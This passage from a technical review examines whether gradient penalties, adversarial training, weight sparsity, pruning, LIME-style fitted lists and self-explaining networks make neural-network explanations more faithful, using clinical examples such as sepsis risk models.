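An L1 gradient penalty favours both threshold functions over the plain sum, so it could remove the leakage. But it favours t = 0.1 over t = 0.5, and would favour an even smaller threshold, because it acts only at the training examples, where the other inputs are exactly zero. Noise in the data would force the threshold to be wider. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.35 favours t = 0.5, since only that function still classifies the altered example correctly. Both methods can produce an explanation that lists only one input, but after training with the gradient penalty, the zero weights on the other inputs may hold only for tiny changes.

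The shorter list correctly identifies the input that produced the prediction, but it wrongly implies that raising one of the other inputs to 1 would have no effect. The plain sum's longer list predicts that effect exactly.

### From adversarial training to gradient penalties

When the perturbations are small, adversarial training acts roughly like an L1 gradient penalty, and Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for simple networks. They measured how sparse the gradients were but did not test whether the sparser gradients were more faithful.

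Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, studied gradient penalties, adversarial training and a method that averages predictions over noisy inputs. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and most random changes to an image lead out of it. Networks trained by any of the three methods responded less to changes that led out of this region than to changes within it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small changes, this is equivalent to having gradients that point along the region. They also prove that an ideal classifier's gradients are zero for the parts of an image that carry no information about the class, such as the background behind a bird.

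This is a reason to expect gradient penalties to reduce leakage too. But their experiments measured how closely the gradients resembled those of a model that generates images, which is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. They also found that models can be too robust, so a stronger penalty is not always better.

An L1 penalty may not produce this alignment when inputs are correlated. If creatinine and urea, measured in standard deviations, always had the same value, a gradient pointing along the data would give them equal coefficients. But an L1 penalty, unlike a squared one, has the same value however the two inputs share a given total effect.

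It is also unclear how much leakage occurs in hospital records. Lactate is always in the same column of a table, and in this respect records resemble the version of BlockMNIST with the digit always at the top, where ordinary gradients worked well. Leakage could still occur if different measurements decide the prediction for different patients, as in Ross and colleagues' synthetic task. Shah and colleagues tested only images and artificial data, so their results do not establish that a gradient penalty makes a patient's list more faithful.

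### Sparser gradients with similar faithfulness

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured sparsity and faithfulness in the same networks. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added step that blurs the network's internal feature maps. For each network, they removed pixels in order of importance, filled the gaps with estimated values, and measured how quickly performance fell. A higher removal score means a faster fall, and so a more faithful ranking of the pixels. ImageNette is a set of photographs from ten easily recognised classes.

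| Images and training | Accuracy | Gini sparsity of the gradients | Removal score of the gradients | Removal score of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Clothes, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Clothes, adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
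| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the gradients much sparser on the first two datasets but barely changed their removal scores. On ImageNette, blurring raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19 with almost no change in sparsity. The explanation method made a bigger difference than the training method. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients scored 0.42 for the ordinary network, while plain gradients scored 0.23 for the adversarially trained one.

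The adversarially trained networks were 10 to 26 percentage points less accurate. When the images changed slightly, their explanations also changed more relative to the change in output. The strength of the training may explain part of the accuracy loss, because Lunk and colleagues used small perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 and found sparser gradients with almost no change in accuracy. On traffic signs, *Smaller is Better* (2025) reports that adversarial training improved removal scores somewhat and that pruning, which removes weights, improved them more.

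Bhusal and colleagues also showed the explanations to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students rated their trust in the model's classification at an average of 2.02 with ordinary training and 3.08 with adversarial training. Yet the adversarially trained networks were less accurate, and their explanations were hardly more faithful by the removal measure. Doctors may react to short lists in the same way.

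### A simpler model or a simpler picture

An explanation can become smoother or shorter because the network changed or because the method of explaining it changed. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They measure complexity as the explanation's average spatial frequency, which is high when neighbouring pixels get very different scores. They treat a smoothed explanation as a description of a smoother substitute for the network, and measure unfaithfulness as the difference between the gradients of the network and the substitute. They call this difference the explanation gap and estimate it from the change in complexity.

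They trained two image networks on ImageNette, one with ReLU units and one with smooth units. They explained each network with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), and Grad-CAM (which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer). Each cell gives the complexity followed by the gap, both multiplied by 10,000.

| Explanation | ReLU network | Smooth network |
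|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 / 0 | 0.202 / 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 / 0.104 | 0.196 / 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 / 0.097 | 0.177 / 0.025 |

Applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network reduced the explanation's complexity by about a quarter but introduced a faithfulness gap. Using smooth units instead halved the complexity of the plain gradient without a gap, because the network itself had become smoother. Changing the model through training can therefore make explanations simpler without making them less faithful.

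A plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, because the measure checks only whether the explanation matches the network's local slopes. A leaked gradient in BlockMNIST would therefore also score zero. The measure does not carry over to hospital records, where column order is arbitrary and neighbouring inputs have no special relationship.

A gradient penalty always changes the network to some extent, but the change may be too local to matter. With t = 0.1 in the ten-input problem, the list shrinks from five inputs to one, while the response to a large change in another input stays the same. To find out whether a penalised network has really become simpler to describe, one can measure its responses without using gradients:

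1. Take a penalised and an unpenalised network with similar accuracy, and the same set of test patients.
2. Replace each input in turn with a fixed alternative, such as its average or the value from another patient, and record how far the log-odds move in each network.
3. Repeat this for groups of related inputs, because a network may rely on urea when creatinine is missing.
4. Compare how many inputs account for most of the movement in each network, and check whether each patient's list names them.

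If the penalised network's output responds mainly to fewer inputs than the other network's, the penalty has simplified the model. If both networks respond alike and only their gradients differ, the penalty has mostly changed how the explanation looks. Even when the network is simpler, the explanation can list the wrong inputs, so the last step includes a separate check.

### Brain tumours

Researchers often judge explanation penalties by whether the pictures look right. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), for example, reports that a penalty for unstable explanations made heatmaps of handwritten digits look much better, while accuracy stayed at 99%. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an improvement extends to faithfulness.

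They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and kept each patient's slices together when splitting the data. Their penalty acts on Grad-CAM heatmaps instead of input gradients, and it grows when flipping or cropping an image does not change the heatmap in the same way. Training did not use radiologists' outlines of the tumours, so these could serve as an independent check.

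| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Slices with the hottest pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps overlapped more with the tumours, but only one of the three measures of faithfulness improved. That was the insertion score, which Akter and colleagues computed by restoring pixels to a blank image, hottest first, and tracking the predicted probability of the class. The deletion score, computed by removing pixels in the same order, got worse, and the score from removing whole regions did not change.

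The changes in insertion and deletion were both 0.05, smaller than the typical variation of 0.06 to 0.07 between data splits, so they may be due to chance. Both changes were reversed for meningiomas, one of the three tumour types, where insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41. The study used only one random starting point for training. It does not show that the penalty harmed faithfulness, but it also found no consistent gain to match the improvement in overlap.

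More overlap with the tumour might not be desirable in a faithful heatmap. Earlier work had shown that information outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice, can reveal the tumour type in this dataset. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, yet the hottest pixel was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices. If the networks relied on such cues, a faithful heatmap should highlight areas outside the tumour, which would warn a radiologist about the model.

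### What removal tests can get wrong

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed inputs. Suppose a linear model has log-odds coefficients of 0.4 for lactate and 0.1 for age, both per standard deviation, and a patient's lactate is 0.5 standard deviations above average and their age is 3 above. Replacing each input with its average changes the log-odds by 0.2 for lactate and 0.3 for age, so age ranks first. Shifting each input by half a standard deviation instead changes the log-odds by 0.2 for lactate and 0.05 for age, so lactate ranks first.

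*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. The best ranking uses each gradient multiplied by its input when inputs are removed by setting them to zero, and the plain gradient when they are removed by adding uniform random noise. In a large image network, changing what replaced the removed inputs also changed the order of more than 15 explanation methods on the deletion test.

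Insertion tests start from an image made entirely of replacement values. Their rankings were more stable, but worryingly, this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike real ones. None of the standard replacements Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the images realistic, but a replacement they designed for each network improved this trade-off. In hospital records, even an average value can be unrealistic, such as an average creatinine in a patient with very high urea.

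Retraining avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs but creates others. The new network may learn to use inputs that the original ignored, so the test partly measures the information in the data instead of what the original network depends on. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their test is uninformative when every input gives the same information about the class, because any subset then works equally well. The blanked-out pixels can also form a shape that reveals the class, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) mentions in its summary of these tests.

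Even the choice between removing and keeping the top inputs can change whether an explanation looks better or worse than random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, ranked pixels from the most positive to the most negative gradient and retrained networks on 10% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63.3% with randomly chosen pixels, 72.6% with the highest-ranked ones and 74.1% with the lowest-ranked ones. The gradients therefore look better than random if the test keeps the top pixels, but worse if it removes them, because the network still does well on the pixels that remain.

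The lowest-ranked pixels include those with large negative gradients, which can be just as informative as those with large positive ones. Shah and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by ranking pixels by the size of their gradients alone. But the two studies are still hard to reconcile. The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that large gradients of either sign mark useful pixels, while Shah and colleagues found small gradients more informative in ordinary ResNets. The networks and ranking rules differed, so neither result settles the question for all networks. For a clinical model, it would be safer to repeat the test with several realistic replacement values and check whether the ranking of explanations stays the same.

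## Do sparse weights make explanations more faithful?

A network with fewer connections has fewer routes along which an input can affect the output. In the 2017 sepsis network, a route runs from an input through one of 50 units and then one of 30 units to the log-odds, so each input has 1,500 routes. If 90% of the weights in every layer were zero, at random, each route would survive with probability 0.1³, leaving an average of 1.5 routes per input. With so few routes, large effects have fewer ways to cancel, and fewer units can change an input's coefficient by switching on or off. A patient's list might then hold over a wider range and better show what the prediction depends on.

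This argument has limits. Sparse weights can't make the gradient more exact for tiny changes, and the gradient can be misleading even in a network with very few non-zero weights. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) needs only one hidden unit and two non-zero weights, but its gradient is zero where its output is highest.

### Three ways to get zeros

The L1 weight penalty, which shortened the lists in the sepsis experiment, acts during training and shrinks every weight, including the ones that survive.

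Pruning, usually done after training, deletes weights that seem unimportant. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Some papers call this "L1 pruning", although it involves no L1 penalty. Further training after pruning can restore some of the lost accuracy.

A third approach limits the number of non-zero weights and enforces the limit during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) start with a dense network, with no forced zeros. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually tighten the limit over the first half of training. The network therefore learns its task while becoming sparse, whereas a network pruned after training has already learned to use all its connections.

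### Pruned classifiers of medical images

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned two standard types of image network. One dataset consisted of chest X-rays with 20 labels, the other of images of eight kinds of skin lesion. They removed up to 95% of the weights, in steps of five percentage points, and compared four rules for choosing them:

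- Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights.
- SNIP multiplies each weight by the rate at which the training loss changes with it, and removes the weights for which the product is closest to zero. The product estimates how much the loss would change without the weight.
- GraSP uses second derivatives to keep the weights that best preserve the gradients needed for further training.
- Random pruning ignores all such information.

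They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and measured faithfulness by masking the hottest regions in 20 steps. The score is the average of (p₀ − p_t)/p₀ over the steps, where p₀ is the original probability of the class and p_t is its probability after step t. A probability that starts at 0.8 and averages 0.4 over the steps gives a score of 0.5.

They also measured how much the highest-scoring fifth of the heatmap's pixels overlapped before and after pruning. This measures stability, not faithfulness, because a network that works differently after pruning should get a different heatmap.

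The next table shows how faithfulness changed, and how many of the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were close to zero with 95% of the weights removed. The ranges cover both datasets and both types of network.

| Pruning rule | Training after pruning | Gradients close to zero at 95% sparsity | Faithfulness as sparsity rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28–66% | – |
| SNIP | Yes | 30–76% | Fairly stable throughout |
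| GraSP | Yes | 76–93% | Fairly stable throughout |
| Magnitude | No | 99–100% | Stable at first, then a sharp collapse |
| Random | No | 96–98% | Close to zero soon after pruning begins |

Grad-CAM weights each of the network's internal feature maps by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map. After heavy magnitude pruning, the feature maps were still active, but these gradients were close to zero, so the heatmaps became weak or diffuse.

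Khalid and colleagues conclude that gradient-informed pruning protects explanations better. However, only the SNIP and GraSP networks had any training after pruning, so, as they acknowledge, the comparison mixes the effects of the pruning rule and retraining. Magnitude pruning might have done much better with retraining. The accuracy of the magnitude-pruned networks also collapsed at high sparsity. A blank heatmap may be a fair description of such a network, because if the class score hardly responds to the image, no region matters much.

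The share of tiny gradients can't be the whole explanation either, because GraSP had many of them and its heatmaps stayed fairly faithful. Even the two better rules mostly just preserved faithfulness, which is useful to a hospital that has to compress a model but is not evidence that sparsity improves explanations.

### Clearer pictures and fragile networks

Some studies do report an improvement. Suwal, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* that moderate pruning of an image network made its explanations both sparser and more faithful. The traffic-sign study *Smaller is Better* also concludes in favour of pruning, but its measurements are less clear.

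The pruning in *Smaller is Better* removed only 10–20% of the weights. Pruning after training changed the Gini sparsity of the explanations for its main networks by at most 0.01. Pruning before training made the explanations for American signs less sparse, by 0.04 to 0.25. Yet the maps from pruned networks looked clearer and, for example, put more emphasis on a pedestrian's outline. The paper attributes this mismatch to the Gini coefficient, which may miss what people see in a picture. That may be right, but judging a map by eye tests whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the network.

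The removal test gave mixed results. On American signs, most pruned networks lost accuracy faster than ordinary networks as the highest-ranked pixels were removed. On German signs, the accuracy curves for the pruned and ordinary networks overlapped.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a faster fall in confidence does not always mean a more faithful ranking. Zhang pruned vision transformers, which are image networks with an architecture similar to language models'. Deleting the highest-ranked pixels lowered confidence faster in the pruned networks than in the original, but so did deleting pixels in random order. The explanation's advantage over random order fell from 0.18 in the original network to 0.14 with 70% of the weights removed and 0.01 with 90% removed. An unpruned network given the same extra training still had an advantage of 0.18.

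The pruned networks were more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random tenth of the internal activations with their averages, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy. The network with 70% of its weights removed kept about half, and the one with 90% removed kept almost none. The result on American signs could reflect the same fragility, since that test measured accuracy only while removing pixels in order from most to least relevant.

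### Removing whole layers

A cruder form of pruning removes whole layers from a language model. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, the parts that pass information between words, from five models with 32 or 36 layers each. They explained the predictions with LIME and Kernel SHAP, a related method that divides the prediction among the inputs, and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on eight datasets. Explanations became less faithful in 67 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method.

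Explanations often became less faithful with little change in accuracy. Removing eight attention layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but the comprehensiveness of its LIME explanations fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The exceptions were mostly with Llama-3. When it classified the sentiment of tweets, removing eight layers raised comprehensiveness from 0.02 to 0.22 and accuracy from 52% to 62%.

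Part of the overall decline may come from lower confidence, which Tropeano and colleagues mention as a possible cause. Suppose two models rank the words equally well, and removing the top words lowers each model's predicted probability to 50%. A model that started at 90% scores 0.40 for comprehensiveness, and one that started at 60% scores 0.10.

They also compared the top-ranked words with words that four people had marked as relevant. The agreement fell only slightly as layers were removed, so a reader who checked whether the explanations looked sensible would probably have missed the loss of faithfulness. Because the remaining layers still had dense weights, the study is only indirect evidence about sparse ones.

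### Circuits inside weight-sparse transformers

The strongest results for sparse weights concern circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks, rather than local linear explanations. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code with a fixed limit on the number of non-zero weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They then looked for circuits in the trained models. A circuit consists of nodes, such as individual hidden units, and edges, the non-zero weights between them.

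For each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, an algorithm learned which nodes to keep and froze all the others at their average activation. It searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. At the same loss, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

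The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for a person to follow. One unit in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Ablation experiments, which disable parts of a network and observe the effect, support these descriptions. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved task performance, while freezing only the circuit severely damaged it. These tests correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but for internal nodes instead of inputs.

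One circuit also correctly predicted an error in the full model. The circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. A list of coefficients for one short piece of code would probably not have revealed this error.

Small circuits can still misrepresent the model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated most of the size advantage but also tested a nonsense task, where the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

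In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun. They were apparently choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name, which the full model did not do. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The experiments mostly set removed activations to zero, and Drori suspects that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, would have produced larger but more faithful circuits.

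In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero, without choosing a task in advance, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The difference is large, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule.

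Pruning after training does not seem to bring the same benefit. In Zhang's vision transformers, the circuit for recognising one class of image contained 15.0% of the nodes before pruning and 15.8% after pruning 70% or 90% of the weights. Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around sparsity, while pruning only thins out a computation that developed without that constraint. Nobody has tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

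### Small networks for patient records

Weight sparsity helps most with explanations of how a network computes its output, provided that the network was trained with sparse weights. There is much less evidence that it improves lists of input coefficients. None of these studies used tables of patient measurements, but a small risk model would avoid some of the difficulties. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, which rules out the largest language models but would matter little for a network with about 4,000 parameters. The risk model's inputs would also already have clear meanings.

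With few enough weights, a clinician could see the whole model. Suppose training under a strict limit produced

log-odds = −2 + 0.8 relu(lactate − 1) + 0.6 relu(age − 0.5 × urine output)

with every input in standard deviations from its average. For a patient with lactate at 0.5, age at 1 and urine output at −0.4, the predicted risk is 22%. The local list gives age a coefficient of 0.6, urine output −0.3 and lactate zero. The formula adds that lactate begins to matter at 1. If this patient's lactate rose to 2, the risk would be 38%.

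A network with h ReLU units has at most 2^h different lists of coefficients, because each unit is either on or off. This model has four lists, which would fit on one page along with the conditions under which each applies. The page would not make the local list more exact, but it would let a reader check which inputs that list applies to and which list replaces it elsewhere. Such a page isn't possible for the sepsis network, which has 80 units.

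It is unknown whether such a small network could predict sepsis deaths better than logistic regression. A fair test would compare it with a dense network of similar AUC and include a random ranking in the removal tests, since a sparse network may be more fragile. The test would also repeat the training from several random starts, because under a tight limit the network may keep creatinine in one run and urea in another.

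## Is a linear model fitted afterwards, or built into the network, more faithful?

A network small enough to print on one page needs no separate explanation. For larger networks, besides penalising weights or gradients, there are two ways to get a short list of coefficients. One is to fit a linear model to the unchanged network's outputs near the patient. The other is to design a network that calculates each prediction from such a list. A fitted list only approximates the network and varies with the fitting method. A built-in list reproduces the patient's score exactly, but its coefficients can still give the wrong change in score when an input changes.

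### How LIME fits a list

LIME needs no access to the network's weights. Explaining one patient's prediction takes five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, for example 1,000, by changing the inputs at random.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the patient. The kernel width sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Use the lasso to select a fixed number of inputs, such as five.
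5. Fit a weighted linear regression with only those inputs, and report its coefficients. This removes the shrinkage that the lasso applied.

The kernel width can change the fitted coefficients a great deal. In the three-input risk model, lactate adds 0.8 relu(lactate − 1) to the log-odds. The example patient has a lactate of 0.5, so the gradient for lactate is zero. If the inputs vary independently and the weighted copies are normally distributed around the patient, the fitted lactate coefficient equals the average gradient over the copies, which is 0.8 times the share of copies with lactate above 1.

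| Spread of lactate among the weighted copies (standard deviations) | Share of copies above 1 | Fitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.32 |

Each coefficient is correct for its own width, but none is a good guide to the effect of a particular change in lactate. If this patient's lactate falls, the log-odds stay the same. If it rises by 1.5 standard deviations to reach 2, the log-odds rise by 0.8, or 0.53 per standard deviation, which is more than any coefficient in the table. The width can also affect whether lactate is listed at all, because the lasso would probably drop it with narrow weighting.

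### Different runs, different lists

Even with a fixed width, LIME can list different inputs for the same patient. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain one breast-cancer prediction 100 times, each time using 1,000 random copies and listing five inputs. Only three inputs appeared in every list. The model and patient stayed the same, so the differences came from the random copies.

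Zhou and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which reads a record hour by hour, to predict sepsis from 25 hourly measurements over 24 hours. LIME treats these as 600 separate inputs. For one patient, two runs of LIME agreed on the most important input only 37% of the time. To compare whole lists of important inputs, they divided the number of inputs that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Lists of five scored 0.26 on average for this patient, about the same as two lists that share two inputs.

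Their remedy, S-LIME, adds copies until the choice of inputs is unlikely to change. The lasso algorithm in LIME adds inputs one at a time. It picks the input most correlated with the residual, the part of the network's output that the inputs chosen so far do not explain. S-LIME compares the top two candidates, whose estimated correlations are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and accepts the leader only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z_α √(2v / n)

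Here n is the number of copies. For each copy, one multiplies the residual by each candidate's value and takes the difference, and v is the variance of that difference. The cut-off z_α comes from the normal distribution and is 1.64 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 allows for sampling error both in this run and in a repeat of it. If the test fails with a p-value of p, S-LIME starts again with

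n′ = n (z_α / z_p)²

copies. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.2, that is about 3,800. When two inputs matter equally, no number of copies would separate them, so the user sets a cap.

With a cap of 100,000 copies, the overlap between lists of five rose from 0.26 to 1.0 for the first sepsis patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for a second. More copies make the answer repeatable, but not necessarily faithful. In the lactate example, they would only give a more precise estimate of 0.25 at a spread of one standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues leave the choice of width to the user and warn that a linear model with a few inputs may not suit a recurrent network.

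### Lists with a guarantee

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) look for lists that have at most k non-zero coefficients and add up exactly to the model's output for the case, a requirement they call anchoring. In their example, a bank's model sets an interest rate of 8% for a customer. The list attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history. LIME also limits the number of inputs, but its fitted line need not pass through the prediction it explains.

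Their method works with yes-or-no inputs, coded as +1 and −1, so a laboratory value has to become a set of ranges. They judge a list w by its relevance error. This compares the model's output f(x) for the patient with its outputs for random altered records z that get the same total from the list:

R(w) = average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))², over records with w · z = w · x

If the model outputs only +1 for death and −1 for survival, relevance error is the share of such records that get the opposite prediction. Fitted coefficients rarely cancel exactly, so these records usually match the patient on every listed input. Relevance error therefore mainly tests whether the list contains the right inputs, much as sufficiency does, and is a weak test of whether the coefficients have the right size.

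Finding the best list is extremely hard in general. Five inputs can be chosen from 47 in about 1.5 million ways, and for each choice, the other 42 inputs can combine in more than 4 trillion ways if all are yes-or-no. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard for ReLU networks. This class combines a search through many candidates (NP) with a count of cases for each candidate (PP), and nobody expects a fast algorithm that solves all such problems exactly. The proof concerns the worst case, so particular networks may be easier.

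Fidelity error, a version of the local fidelity measure, is much easier to estimate, because it is an average over all the altered records:

F(w) = average of ¼(w · z − f(z))²

Koriche and colleagues prove that for any anchored list with at most k inputs,

R(w) ≤ (1 + e^(−c))^k · F(w)

The number c sets how closely the altered records cluster around the patient. Each input keeps the patient's value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c)), independently of the others. All k listed inputs therefore keep their values with probability at least (1 + e^(−c))^(−k), and the list gives every such record the same total. Anchoring makes that total equal to f(x), so the fidelity loss and the relevance loss are the same on these records. The average loss on these records can't exceed the average loss over all records divided by the share that these records make up, which gives the bound.

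With five inputs, the factor is 4.8 when each input changes with a probability of 27%, and 1.3 when the probability is about 5%. The bound guarantees that a low fidelity error means a low relevance error, but the converse doesn't hold, because a list can include the right inputs and still predict poorly for records that differ on them.

The experiments used neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, with ten cases from each. LIME's lists missed the model's output in all 160 cases. On heart-disease data, LIME and the best anchored lists had almost the same fidelity error (0.161 and 0.162). But about 12% of the records matching LIME's list got the opposite prediction, compared with 7% for the anchored list (relevance errors of 0.124 and 0.070). LIME had the higher relevance error on 15 datasets and tied on the other. On four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of altered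 records, anchored lists based on 100 records did better than LIME with 100,000.

These results favour anchoring, but the errors varied widely between cases, and relevance error is the measure the new method is designed to reduce. The altered records are also unrealistic. Koriche and colleagues split most numerical inputs into four ranges, each with its own yes-or-no column, and the columns change independently, so an altered record can place a patient's lactate in two ranges at once, or in none.

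### Matching the network but losing its advantage

A fitted model can match a network closely and still leave out what made the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured this with surrogates, simpler models that imitate a network's outputs. Each surrogate was a single linear model g for a whole dataset, and its score was

1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

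On medical insurance cost data, the surrogate scored 0.92, where 1 means perfect imitation. The next comparison was with the actual costs, using R², the share of the variation that a model explains.

| Model | R² for actual insurance costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The surrogate predicted costs worse than a linear model fitted without the network. Some gap is unavoidable on the training data, because ordinary regression gives the best linear fit to the costs there. But the size of the gap suggests that much of the network's advantage came from the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

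In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian homes in the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate imitated the network about equally well in that range and in the top 10%, with fidelity scores near 0.65. Its typical prediction error was 0.20 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.09 lower in the top range. The fidelity scores did not reflect that the network had lost its accuracy advantage on unfamiliar data.

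These are global surrogates, and a local list could fit an individual patient much better. The same check would still be useful for local lists. If their predictions are no more accurate than a plain logistic regression's, the lists probably do not describe what the network adds.

### Coefficients that add up to the score

A built-in explanation avoids the fitting error. The usual form is

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θ_D(x)x_D

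where a neural network computes the coefficients θ₁(x) to θ_D(x) for each patient. The explanation consists of the same numbers that produce the prediction, so it always adds up. But when an input changes, the coefficients can change too. By the product rule, the gradient for input j is

∂f/∂x_j = θ_j(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂θᵢ/∂x_j

The second term is missing from the displayed list. Suppose a model's log-odds are 0.2 × lactate + 0.1 × age + 0.2 × lactate × age, in standard deviations from the average. One can write this in the required form in several ways, depending on where the product of lactate and age goes. For a patient with lactate at 2 and age at 1, two of them give these coefficients:

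| | Lactate | Age | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2 + 0.2 × age) × lactate + 0.1 × age | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 × lactate + (0.1 + 0.2 × lactate) × age | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gradient | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |

Both lists describe the same function and add up to the same score, but they rank lactate and age in opposite orders. The upper list implies that one more standard deviation of age would add 0.1 to the log-odds, but it actually adds 0.5.

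In an even more extreme case, any function can be written in this form with a single coefficient, f(x)/x₁, as long as x₁ is not zero. The explanation for a model that depends only on lactate could then list only age. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, acknowledge that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

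### Penalising the missing term

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

λ ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)‖

This is the size of the missing term. In the example it is 0.4 for the upper list and 0.2 for the lower, so training would favour the lower one. Their networks can also use a small number of learned concepts instead of the raw inputs. The penalty then includes the rate at which each concept changes with the inputs. The penalty does not favour zeros, so with raw inputs the list can be long.

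No list for the example can bring the penalty to zero, because multiplying the gradient's entries by the inputs gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, but the list has to add up to 0.9. A smooth model with a fixed constant can satisfy both requirements for every possible patient only if it is linear. The penalty strength therefore determines how far the model can depart from linearity before the displayed coefficients stop working as slopes.

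The loss of accuracy can be small. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.1% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty. On data about criminal defendants, a self-explaining network classified 82.0% of cases correctly, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. On the defendant data and a breast-cancer dataset, stronger penalties made the explanations more stable, and a moderate penalty often also improved accuracy.

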